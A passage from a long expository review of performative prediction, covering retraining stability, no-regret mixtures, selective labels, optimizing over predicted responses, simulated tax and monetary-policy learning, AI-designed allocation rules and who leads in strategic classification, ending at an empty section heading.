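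Wisconsin ran a system of this kind from 2012 to 2023. The state's education department used more than 40 features to give schools a dropout-risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9 (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier work on the Wisconsin data as evidence that the chance of graduation jumped at the cutoff and was higher for pupils whose scores fell below it. The reason for any such jump is hard to establish, because the department didn't tell schools how to act on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what they did. But an effective intervention that starts at a cutoff will produce a jump. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover such cases, because a tiny change in the model can then cause a large change in the data.

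If the data change continuously with the model, without jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions, but the planner may be unable to find it when people respond strongly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding one is *PPAD-complete* once ρ is above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general method is known, and finding a Nash equilibrium in a game is among the hardest of them. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the model. Planners can still find an approximately stable model quickly when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount that is very small compared with the precision they want. For larger ρ, some problems require exponentially many rounds of retraining, no matter how the planner chooses which model to deploy next.

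These are worst cases, and a particular lender may never face one. But a planner whose model keeps swinging from one retraining to the next can't assume that a better search method would find a stable model.

### Deploying a mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the planner use several models and pick one at random for each person. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the data from everyone the planner judged, whichever model it used for each person.

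They prove that such mixtures come from any *no-regret learner*, an algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose the algorithm deploys T models in turn, and the planner observes one record under each. By definition, the algorithm's total loss on those records exceeds that of the best single model by at most Regret(T), which grows more slowly than T. So the average excess is at most Regret(T)/T. The same bound holds in expectation when each record is replaced with the data its model produces on average, because differences due to luck cancel out. An equal mixture of all T models is therefore stable to within Regret(T)/T.

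This proof assumes nothing about how people respond. Their reactions can be arbitrarily strong or abrupt, because no-regret algorithms keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the record.

If the loss is strongly convex, ordinary retraining becomes a no-regret algorithm when the planner fits each new model to all past data instead of only the latest. In the alternating example, each new θ is then the average of all earlier outcomes. Starting from 1, the first eight models are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57. From the third round on, every second model is exactly 0.5, and the others are above 0.5 by a shrinking amount.

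Such a mixture is nearly stable. For example, one mixture gives equal weight to the models ½ and 0.51. The model ½ produces the outcome 1 and a loss of 0.25, and the model 0.51 produces the outcome 0 and a loss of 0.51², or 0.2601. The average loss is about 0.255. The combined data are half ones and half zeros, and the best single model for them is ½, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.005 of stable, and this difference in loss disappears as the second model approaches ½.

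An equal mixture of the original alternating models, 0 and 1, would not work, because each has a loss of 1 on the data that results from its use. A constant prediction of ½ would have had a loss of 0.25 on that data.

Farina and Perdomo extend the argument to several planners whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier results for that case required a joint limit on the planners' influence, which became harder to meet with each additional planner. The argument also covers people who respond to the whole history of models, but the guarantee then applies to the sequence of models the planner deployed rather than to a mixture it could keep using.

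When a planner uses a mixture, two identical pupils can receive scores from different models, and one may get help while the other does not. The planner can avoid this if the response is weak enough. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), shows that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture produces a single stable model.

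### The number of deployments

The second paper is mainly about how many models a planner must try. Farina and Perdomo imagine a social-media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For squared error on forecasts between 0 and 1, their earlier bound for retraining on all past data is (ln T + 1)/T after T models. Under that bound, getting within 0.01 of stability could take about 770 models, or some twenty years at three dozen a year, and getting within 0.001 could take more than 10,000 models.

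Their newer method searches by elimination. The planner deploys a model and uses the resulting data to measure which direction of change in the parameters would reduce the loss. The planner then discards the part of the remaining parameter space that lies in the other direction and picks the next model from the rest. When the space is small enough, the planner computes each deployed model's weight in the mixture, which requires no further deployments. For a model with d parameters and a target precision of δ, the number of deployments is roughly d × log(1/δ), up to smaller factors. Each tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total by ten or more. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when δ is below 1/d.

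This is an improvement for a credit score with ten weights, but it helps much less with a neural network with millions of parameters, because the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters, d. Such networks also usually lack the convex loss that the method requires. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which every mixture is at least 0.25 away from stable. The results therefore allow people to respond in any way, but they restrict the kind of model the planner can use.

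### Learning only from accepted people

All of these results assume that the planner sees what happens to everyone. But a lender sees repayments only from people who got a loan, and a hospital learns a diagnosis only for patients it tests. This is called *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on such data can go badly wrong even when people don't respond to the model.

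In their example, 90% of applicants are of one type and 10% are of another, and everyone would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, which may be zero or positive. A positive weight raises the predicted chance of repayment for the smaller group and lowers it equally for the larger one. With data on everyone, the best weight is zero, which treats the two groups alike. But a lender that starts with any positive weight accepts only the smaller group. All of them repay, so refitting the model pushes the weight as high as it can go. The lender ends up nearly certain that the other 90% of applicants are bad risks, and it sees no evidence to the contrary because it never lends to them.

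This model is stable only in the sense that retraining on accepted borrowers leaves it unchanged. It can still be as far from the true stable model as the permitted range allows.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining. For each rejected applicant, the lender estimates a range for the chance of repayment, based on similar people it has accepted, and fits the model against the worst case in that range. They tested this in a simulated lending market over 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. The credit scores came from real data, but the applicants' responses were simulated. The lender had to keep approval rates for black and white applicants close. Of the methods tested, the cautious one came closest to the performance of a lender that saw everyone's outcome. Reusing accepted borrowers' data from earlier rounds, as Khorsandi and colleagues do, still leaves out anyone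 the lender has always rejected, and it performed almost the same as learning from accepted people alone.

The ranges depend on how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to a similar one. A lender that uses a strict cutoff can't learn this from accepted borrowers alone. In most experiments, the researchers assumed that the lender knew the figure. In one, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A real lender could do the same if it was willing to bear the losses.

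### What stability leaves out

A stable model can lead to a bad result even with complete data. The school example shows this most clearly. The table compares three ways for the education department to choose θ.

| Policy | Average loss | Lowest loss of any single model on the same data | Share of pupils who graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | half |
| Equal mixture of ½ and 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.25 | half |
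| Always ½ | 0.25 | 0 | all |

The mixture is almost stable, but half of the pupils drop out, although help would have worked for all of them. If θ is always ½, every pupil gets help and graduates. But this policy is not stable, because a forecast of 1 would have fit the resulting data perfectly. A department that retrained would therefore raise its forecast, and pupils would stop getting help. The average loss is almost the same for these two policies because it measures only how accurate the forecasts are, not how many pupils graduate.

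Changing the loss to something the public cares about does not solve the problem. The planner in the earlier inflation example shared the public's preferences. If people expect whatever inflation they saw last, its choices of ½, ¾ and so on towards 1 are repeated risk minimization, and each choice halves the distance to the stable point. Retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but the resulting loss is 2, compared with 1 under a commitment to zero inflation. Discretion and retraining have the same fault here: both take people's current behaviour as given, as the government did in Kydland and Prescott's tax-credit simulation. Farina and Perdomo note that in extreme cases a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all models.

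Defenders of retraining can reply that such results need a strong response. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex, every stable model lies close to every performatively optimal one:

distance ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. If people respond weakly, ε is small, and a planner that retrains does nearly as well as one that predicts the response perfectly.

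How reassuring the theorem is depends on the values of its constants. In the bank example, L is 1, ε is one half and γ is 2, so the theorem guarantees only that the stable and optimal forecasts are within 50 percentage points of each other. They are actually 8 points apart, since the stable forecast is 8% and the forecast with the lowest performative risk is zero. A forecast of zero would be slightly wrong but would keep defaults at 4%, so twice as many borrowers default under the stable forecast. If defaults rose by only a hundredth of a point for each point of the forecast, the theorem would guarantee that the two forecasts were within one percentage point of each other. The default rate under the stable forecast would then be 4.04%, and the bank would have little to gain from predicting the response.

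## The case for optimizing over the predicted response

Retraining costs a planner little when people respond weakly. When they respond strongly, a stable model can be a poor choice, and the planner may do better by working out what people would do under each policy it could adopt. It then looks for the performatively optimal model:

optimal θ = the θ that minimizes E[loss(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ)

Unlike retraining, this approach evaluates each candidate model on the data that model would produce, so the planner has to find out or guess how people would behave under policies it has never used.

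### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues compare stable and optimal models using a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin can stand for a borrower who may or may not repay. Suppose that half of a bank's borrowers have steady wages (X = 1) and half have irregular ones (X = −1). The bank forecasts a chance of repayment of ½ + θX, and the true chance is

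½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of wages alone and ε is the effect of the forecast. A more favorable forecast lowers the interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay. If μ is 0.2, ε is 0.25 and the bank ignores wages (θ = 0), 70% of steady earners and 30% of irregular earners repay. A higher θ widens the gap between the two groups in both forecasts and repayment rates.

The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. For a borrower with a true chance p and a forecast f, it averages p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first part reflects how unpredictable the borrower is, which is greatest when p is ½. The second part is the error in the forecast. With the bank's formulas for p and f, the sum is

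PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The stable model is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. It forecasts that 76.7% of steady earners will repay, and 76.7% do, so refitting doesn't change the model. Its performative risk is 0.179. The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. It has the lowest performative risk, 0.17, even though its forecasts are off by ten percentage points for every borrower. It forecasts 90% repayment for steady earners, of whom 80% repay, and 10% for irregular earners, of whom 20% repay.

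### Why retraining abandons the optimal model

Retraining the optimal model on the data collected under it raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.175. The best fit to those data, θ = 0.3, has a loss of 0.16 on them, but borrowers respond to the new interest rates once the bank deploys the new model. The table shows what happens if the bank keeps retraining.

| θ in force | Forecast for steady earners | Steady earners who repay | Performative risk | Loss of the best refit on the same data |
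|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 77.5% | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| 0.275 | 77.5% | 76.9% | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 | 0.179 |

Each refit improves the fit to the current data but raises the risk once people respond. Discretion leads a central bank into inflation in the same way. In this sense, retraining is like discretion, while the optimal model resembles commitment.

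The likeness is also mathematical. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) splits the slope of the performative risk into a direct effect, with the data held fixed, and an effect through people's response. In the bank's case, at θ = 0.4, a small increase in θ directly raises the loss at a rate of 0.2 per unit, and the response lowers it at the same rate. The two effects cancel, so the bank has nothing to gain by changing θ. A bank that retrains ignores the response and lowers θ, much as Kydland and Prescott's discretionary planner ignores the effect of its policy on earlier decisions.

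The bank's position differs from a central bank's because its borrowers respond only to the model in force and have no expectations about the next one. A bank that has drifted to 0.267 can return to 0.4 and will get a risk of 0.17 as soon as borrowers respond, whatever it did before. It only has to stop refitting, and nobody has to believe a promise. A central bank that has let inflation rise has a harder task, because it must convince people that it will behave differently in future. If borrowers did look ahead, for instance by putting off a loan until the next model came out, D(θ) would be the wrong description of their behavior, and the bank would be optimizing against the wrong response.

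### Steering people towards predictable outcomes

The optimal model's forecasts are less accurate than the stable model's, but its risk is lower because borrowers have become easier to predict. Repayment among steady earners is 80%, up from 76.7% under the stable model, and repayment among irregular earners is 20%, down from 23.3%. Half of all borrowers repay under either model. The bank's average error falls, but some irregular earners default who would have repaid under the stable model.

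Steering sometimes helps people. In the earlier example of a bank whose forecasts raise defaults, the forecast with the lowest performative risk also kept defaults as low as possible. Now suppose the bank has a second group, whose default rate is 30% plus half the forecast, rather than 4% plus half the forecast as in the first group.

| Forecast for the second group | Share that defaults | Performative risk |
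|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% (optimal) | 80% | 0.20 |

For this group, the lowest risk comes from forecasting that everyone will default and charging them accordingly, which drives 80% of them into default. The bank minimizes squared error for both groups, and squared error is low when nearly everyone does the same thing, whether they repay or default.

Any policy that people respond to will steer them somewhere, so refusing to optimize would not avoid the problem. Retraining, for example, takes the second group to a default rate of 60%, when a forecast of zero would have kept it at 30%. Some policies, such as a petrol tax, steer people on purpose. Steering serves only the planner's convenience when the objective rewards predictability and leaves out what happens to people.

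The remedy is to include the outcome in the objective, and in this example a small weight is enough. Suppose a completely wrong forecast has a loss of 1 and each default adds c to the loss. Raising the forecast from 0% to 100% lowers the expected squared error by 0.1 but adds half a default per borrower, so for any c above 0.2 the best forecast is zero. Many real planners already care about such an outcome. Lenders, for example, lose money on defaults. The danger is greater when a system is trained only for accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues note that recommendations shape people's preferences, so a recommender scored on predicting clicks could do better by narrowing its users' tastes.

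### Finding a better model by trial

One way to find the optimal model is to assume a form for people's response, such as a straight line, estimate it from past deployments and optimize over the result. Du and colleagues propose a method that needs no such assumption. It uses the planner's own loss function, which the planner usually knows even if it knows nothing about how people respond. The planner can compute the loss that any nearby model would have had on the records produced by the current model. It has to deploy a new model only to measure the effect of people's response.

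Suppose that the bank in the coin example is using θ = 0.3 and has enough borrowers to ignore sampling error. One round of the method then goes as follows:

1. The bank computes the loss of nearby models on its existing records. These alone would lead it to lower θ to 0.275, as in retraining.
2. It deploys θ = 0.31 for a while and computes the loss that the old model, 0.3, would have had on the new records. This loss is lower by 0.0015, so the response reduces the loss by 0.15 per unit of θ.
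3. It adds the two effects together and looks for the lowest predicted risk within a limited distance of 0.3, called the trust region. If the region is wide enough, the answer is θ = 0.35, with a predicted risk of 0.1725.
4. It deploys 0.35 and finds a risk of about 0.1713. The improvement is even larger than predicted, so the bank keeps the new model. If the improvement had fallen well short, the bank would have gone back to 0.3 and searched a smaller region next time.

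A second round leads to 0.375, and later rounds approach 0.4, the optimal model that retraining moves away from.

Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method reaches a point where the slope of the performative risk is within a chosen tolerance of zero. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many rounds and sixteen times as many records per round under their bounds, although their experiments suggest that the method often needs less. The point it reaches may be only a local optimum. Du and colleagues give an example in which the loss is strongly convex and people respond smoothly, yet the performative risk has two separate low points.

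The number of deployments is probably the larger obstacle. Each round takes one deployment for each model parameter, plus one for the proposed step. A credit score with ten weights needs eleven deployments per round, so a company that deploys 36 models a year could finish about three rounds a year.

In tests on credit records and US income data with simulated responses, methods that assumed a straight-line response did best when everyone responded that way. When the population contained two groups that responded in opposite directions, the trust-region method came closest to a zero slope, and one of the rival methods ended up further from it than it had started. A planner with good reason to trust its theory of the response should therefore use that theory, because the planner will then need less data. Du and colleagues also point out that trial deployments can affect people even if the planner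 rejects the step. For example, a borrower who applies during a trial may pay a higher interest rate because of it.

### Simulated workers and the AI Economist

A planner can experiment on simulated people instead of real ones. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) does this for income tax. Its simulated economy contains four or ten workers who gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for money. Skilled builders earn up to three times as much per house as unskilled ones. The simulation runs for ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers.

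The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that bring more reward. A worker's reward is income after tax minus the effort of earning it, and the planner's reward is social welfare. Zheng and colleagues call this two-level learning because the planner learns which taxes work best while the workers learn how to respond to them.

Such learning is unstable because each side's best action keeps changing with the other's. Workers who face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working, and the planner then learns from their inactivity. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the effort of work gradually, and then taxes. The taxes were random at first, so workers learned to cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to optimize. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve.

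Zheng and colleagues mainly compared the learned taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their *elasticity*, a measure of how strongly incomes respond to tax. The formula assumes that each worker's choices don't affect the others. In a simple economy where that is true, the learned taxes closely matched the formula's. In the trading economy, they did better than the formula's on both welfare measures.

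| Welfare measure | Gain over the Saez formula, 4 workers | Gain, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing, with more weight on people with low incomes | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by total income | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula did worse here because the workers depended on one another. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorer workers who sold these materials lost income even though their own tax rates had not changed. The standard estimate of the elasticity from the simulation's tax and income records was about 0.87, but the formula gave its best results with a value of about 3. The table shows the formula's results with that best-performing value, so an economist relying on the standard estimate would have done worse than the table shows.

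The workers also learned to game the tax. In the four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes, so high earners could pay less by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate is 40% on income between 50 and 150 coins and 10% on everything else. Someone who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 90 in total, but someone who earns 50 in the first year and 250 in the second pays only 60. The workers did not do this under a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax, because its rates only rise with income and uneven earnings would have increased their tax. The learned schedule lost some revenue to this gaming but still raised more than any of the alternatives.

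Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to every tax schedule. This is true within the simulation, but the designers chose the workers' preferences, skills and options, and left out options that real people have, such as hiding income. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" for this reason and because the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare measure. Zheng and colleagues also say the results are not ready for use in real policy.

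A larger simulation does not necessarily make the results more believable. Rawat describes a later simulation with ten thousand households, calibrated to US data, in which households again learned to avoid tax. In another, with a thousand households, the learned policy achieved a fourfold gain in output per person over the Saez formula. It is hard to believe that tax policy could do this in a real economy, so the gain is probably due more to how the simulation was built than to the tax policy.

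Rawat also warns that in most of this research, convergence means only that training has stopped changing the policy, which does not prove that the planner has found the best tax or that the workers have found their best response to it. Zheng and colleagues got similar tax schedules from repeated runs of the same economy, which offers some reassurance.

### Interest rates learned from past data

A simulation can also be estimated from historical data, so that it reflects how people actually behaved. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) used quarterly US data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and output depend on their own past values and on interest rates. They then had a simulated central bank learn an interest-rate rule in the estimated economy. The bank's loss averaged the squared distance of inflation from 2% and the squared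 distance of output from its sustainable level.

To evaluate the rules, Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed the twenty years with the same shocks but different interest rates. The middle column of the table gives the results when a neural network represents the economy. The last column gives the average variance of inflation and output in a separate test in eleven other economic models, scaled so that the Taylor rule's is 1.

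| Interest-rate policy | Loss in the replayed history | Variance in other models |
|---|---|---|
| What the Federal Reserve actually did | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 7.36 | 1 |
| Taylor rule with twice the weight on output | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Learned linear rule, current quarter only | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Learned linear rule, current and previous quarter | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Best learned nonlinear rule | 1.04 | not tested |

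The learned linear rules reduce the loss by 35% and 38% compared with the Federal Reserve's actual record, and the best nonlinear rule reduces it by about 45%. The gains over the best existing rule are smaller, at about 9% for the better linear rule and 19% for the nonlinear one. When Hinterlang and Tänzer represented the economy with linear equations instead, the best learned rule improved on the actual record by only about 6%.

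The Lucas critique applies to this exercise, because the equations describe how firms and households behaved under the policy of the time. Hinterlang and Tänzer raise this objection but argue that the effect should be small, because the Federal Reserve was in practice already aiming for stable inflation throughout the period, and their rules change only how it responds to events.

This is a reasonable defence of small changes in policy, but an oddity in the artificial economy makes it less convincing. When output is below its sustainable level, the neural network predicts that higher interest rates will raise inflation. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. A central bank that learns in this economy will treat that coincidence as a reliable effect of interest rates and may base its policy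 on it. The oddity also explains much of the Taylor rule's very poor score of 7.36. The same rule scored 1.96 in the linear economy, close to the actual record.

The other eleven models provide a better test, because in most of them people's expectations adjust to the rule in force. Of the two learned linear rules, the one that had done better in the replayed history was 11% worse than the Taylor rule on average in these models, and the other was 19% better. A planner that had chosen between them by their performance on past data would have picked the worse one. The nonlinear rules, including the one with the most impressive result, have the least evidence behind them, because Hinterlang and Tänzer could not run them in these models.

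Another option is to let the simulated public learn too. Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, propose such learning as a general way to represent people who are not perfectly rational. In Rawat's account of such work, a simulated household learned to behave steadily under some combinations of tax and interest-rate rules where an older theory of learning predicts that people's behaviour never becomes steady. The predicted response to a policy can therefore depend on how the modeller assumes people learn, even if the economy is otherwise the same.

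### Allocation rules tested on real people

Some researchers have had real people play games under rules that an AI system designed. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an online investment game for groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players decide how many coins to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60%. A rule determines how to divide the fund, and players earn real money from the game.

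Koster and colleagues compared three familiar rules. The first divides the fund equally. The second pays each player in proportion to the coins they put in. The third pays in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in, so a poor player who gives 1 coin out of 2 gets as much as a rich player who gives 5 out of 10. The next table shows how many coins players have at the end of a round if the poor players have 2 coins each and give 1.

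| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player, giving 5 | Rich player, giving nothing | Each poor player, if the rich one gives 5 | Each poor player, if the rich one gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 8.2 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| By coins given | 13 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| By share of own coins given | 8.2 | 10 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The first and third rules help the poor players only if the rich player gives, and under both the rich player does better by giving nothing. The second rule gives the rich player a reason to contribute but doesn't reduce the inequality. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time when the fund was divided equally and rose when payment depended on how many coins each player gave. Under the third rule, rich players gave less when the others were poorer.

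To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. An AI system then learned a rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played under the rule. The researchers used these groups' choices to improve the virtual players, then repeated the process.

In the final test, 2,508 people played under the AI system's rule and one of the familiar rules, then voted on which to use for a further round with real money. The AI system's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against payment by coins given and 54.5% against payment by share given. The last margin is small, and where inequality was greatest, the AI system's rule won 47.4% of votes against payment by share and had no reliable advantage. Like payment by share, the AI system's rule pays people mainly according to the share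 of their coins they give, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half.

Koster and colleagues also tested whether the human data were necessary. They trained a second AI system in the same way, but with virtual players who learned to maximize their own earnings, much like the workers in the AI Economist. Of 736 people who played under both rules, 57.2% preferred the one based on imitated humans. When incomes were unequal, the rule based on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who hold a majority of the votes. Under that rule, rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules did equally well. The assumption that players are rational therefore failed in the unequal games, which most resemble the problem of setting taxes.

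*Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research by Tacchetti and colleagues (2025), discusses the case in which all players started equal. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute is then the ideal rule if they are fully informed and rational, because everyone gains by contributing everything. But the players had to learn the rule from experience. The AI system paid generous contributors even more than their proportional share, presumably so that people would learn sooner that contributing benefits them, and its rule won more votes than the ideal one. A plan based only on how people behave once they have finished learning would have missed the advantage of this extra payment.

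Rawat adds a warning from the same review that models built by imitating people are not robust against opponents who expect the planner to model them. Koster's players had little reason to mislead the AI system, because each rule stayed fixed while they played. A borrower who deals with the same lender for years has more to gain from misleading it.

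## Whether the planner or the population adapts faster

Unlike the rules in the investment game, many AI systems change before people have learned to respond to them, because the systems update within hours and people take weeks or years to change their habits. In most of the theory so far, the planner moves first and people respond to the policy in force. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on which side updates more often. They call a planner *proactive* if it updates less often than people do, which makes it the leader, and *reactive* if it updates more often, which makes it the follower.

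Their example is a spam filter. Suppose the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week. A new wording may get past the filter on Monday morning, but by the afternoon the filter has retrained on it. Nearly all of the week's clicks depend on the retrained filter, so a sensible spammer picks the wording that will do best after the filter has reacted. If the filter stayed the same for months, spammers would have time to find the wording that best beats it, and the planner would have to allow for this when choosing the filter.

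Let μ be the population's behaviour, θ the planner's model and R(μ, θ) the population's loss. If the planner adapts more slowly than the population, people choose μ to minimize R(μ, θ) with θ fixed. If the planner adapts faster, they minimize R(μ, θ*(μ)), where θ*(μ) is the model that best fits μ. In both cases the faster side settles on its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side can take that response into account when it chooses.

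### What the two theorems require

The theorem for a slow planner uses a trial-and-error method. At each release, the planner shifts its model slightly in a random direction, waits for people to adapt and measures the loss. It then moves the model in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to the loss. The model moves further away from directions with higher loss, so the risk falls on average.

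Zrnic and colleagues prove that the planner's average risk then approaches its Stackelberg value, under three main conditions:

- The performative risk is convex and doesn't change abruptly with the model.
- The planner's loss is bounded and doesn't change abruptly with people's behaviour.
- People are no-regret learners between releases, while the model stays the same.

If people revise their behaviour often enough between releases, the planner's total regret over T releases of a model with d parameters grows no faster than √d × T^(3/4). Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes sixteen times as many releases. Du and colleagues' example with two low points showed that the first condition is also demanding.

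A fast planner needs only ordinary retraining, as long as it reaches the best fit to people's current behaviour before they change it again. The theorem for this case requires more of the population. People's average result must approach that of the best fixed behaviour *given the planner's reaction to it*, and their next move must depend continuously on past events. The range of possible behaviour must be bounded, and neither side's risk as leader may change abruptly. Both sides' average losses then approach those of the equilibrium in which the population leads. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so this could take a very long time.

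### When both sides gain if the population leads

Zrnic and colleagues show that in some standard prediction problems the planner does better as the follower than as the leader. A numerical example illustrates their linear regression result. Suppose a planner predicts an outcome as θ times a feature x, which has mean zero and variance 1. The outcome rises by 1 on average for each point of the true feature. Everyone wants a high prediction and can inflate x by up to 3 points without changing the outcome. The table shows the best-fitting weight θ for various amounts of inflation. The error excludes noise that no model could predict, and a planner that ignored x would have an error of 1.

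| Points everyone adds | Best-fitting weight θ | Gain in each prediction | Planner's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the planner leads, people add the full 3 points under any positive weight, because every extra point raises their prediction. The best weight the planner can commit to is 0.1, which gives the results in the last row. If the population leads, people know that the weight will fall as they add more, so they stop at 1 point. Their gain is then 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the planner's error is 0.5 instead of 0.9.

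This example depends on the planner's model having no constant term. If it had one, the planner could subtract the points that everyone had added, as with the 30 extra texts earlier, and neither side's result would depend on who led.

*Logistic regression*, which predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, is closer to lending or spam filtering. In the version that Zrnic and colleagues study, outcomes are fixed and only unqualified people change their features, up to some limit. They prove that neither side does worse when the population leads, whatever the original data look like. The proof has two parts:

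- **The planner.** The more unqualified people raise their scores, the larger the planner's loss. When they respond to a fixed model, they raise their scores as far as they can, which is the worst they can do to that model. When they move first, the planner can fit its model to whatever they did.
- **The population.** People who lead could always make the same change that they would have made as followers. The planner's best fit would then be the same model as before, so they would lose nothing, and some other change may bring them more.

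These results suggest that a planner does not always do better by committing to a model. In both regressions, the best model to commit to is also performatively stable, so committing does no better than retraining when people look only at the current model, and does worse than following when people look ahead. On the flood plain, the government lost three points by following instead of committing. Following helps the planner when people who foresee its reaction hold back, but hurts it when they use that reaction to get something the planner would rather not give, such as dams.

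Commitment could still help if the planner committed to a reaction instead of a fixed model. In the regression example, it could promise a weight of 1 as long as people add no more than 0.1 points on average, and threaten to ignore x otherwise. A population acting as one would add 0.1, and the planner's squared error would be 0.01. But people have to believe the threat, and they may doubt it because a planner faced with more inflation would rather refit than ignore x.

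A more serious limitation is that Zrnic and colleagues treat the population as a single player. When everyone adds 1 point and the weight is 0.5, one person who added 3 would gain 1.5 instead of 0.5 and hardly affect the weight. Everyone has the same temptation, and one person's restraint would not hold the weight in place, just as no single saver could keep the tax on savings low. The gains from letting the population lead are therefore most plausible for a few large players or a group that can coordinate.

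Zrnic and colleagues also simulated logistic regression with 100 data points. In the first experiments, the single feature averaged 2 for qualified people and −2 for unqualified people. The slower side moved 50,000 times, and the faster side updated 200 times for each move. When unqualified people could shift their feature by up to 2 and made up half or 90% of the population, both sides did better with the population leading. When they made up only 10%, or could shift by at most 1, the long-run result was the same whichever side led, though both sides generally did better before reaching it when the population led.

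Other experiments used two features and replaced the limit with a penalty that grew with the square of the shift. When the penalty was small, both sides again did better if the population led. With a penalty twenty times as large, the gap shrank, and it vanished when 90% of people were qualified. So the order of play mattered most when gaming was easy and many people had a reason to do it. Spammers who adapt weekly would need more than 900 years to make 50,000 moves, so outcomes along the way probably matter more than the long-run result.

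### Drivers who log off together

Uber's surge pricing is a fast planner of this kind. The algorithm raises fares in an area when demand is high and few drivers are available. *Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) identified ways in which drivers regained some control over the software that manages them, including gaming it. According to the University of Warwick's August 2017 description of the research, the researchers interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from UberPeople.net, a drivers' forum. They found drivers organizing mass switch-offs, logging off together so that the shortage would push up fares. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week.

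A driver who logs off at the normal fare earns nothing from Uber while offline. Logging off makes sense only because the algorithm will react, so in this interaction the drivers lead. Each driver would rather stay online and pick up passengers while the others log off, so they also need to coordinate, which the forum helped them do.

In the same research, one driver could lead alone. Uber expected drivers to accept shared rides, which many disliked. This driver reported that the system stopped sending him these requests after he ignored them for two or three days, and that he hadn't received one for months. He joked that Uber thought it was punishing him. He could do this without other drivers because the system reacted to each driver separately.

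This is good evidence that some drivers understood the algorithm's reaction and tried to use it. It doesn't show how often the switch-offs worked or how much drivers earned from them. Unlike in the regression examples, the planner's side probably didn't gain from following, since passengers paid more and waited longer because of a shortage that drivers had created.

### When a better model makes the planner worse off

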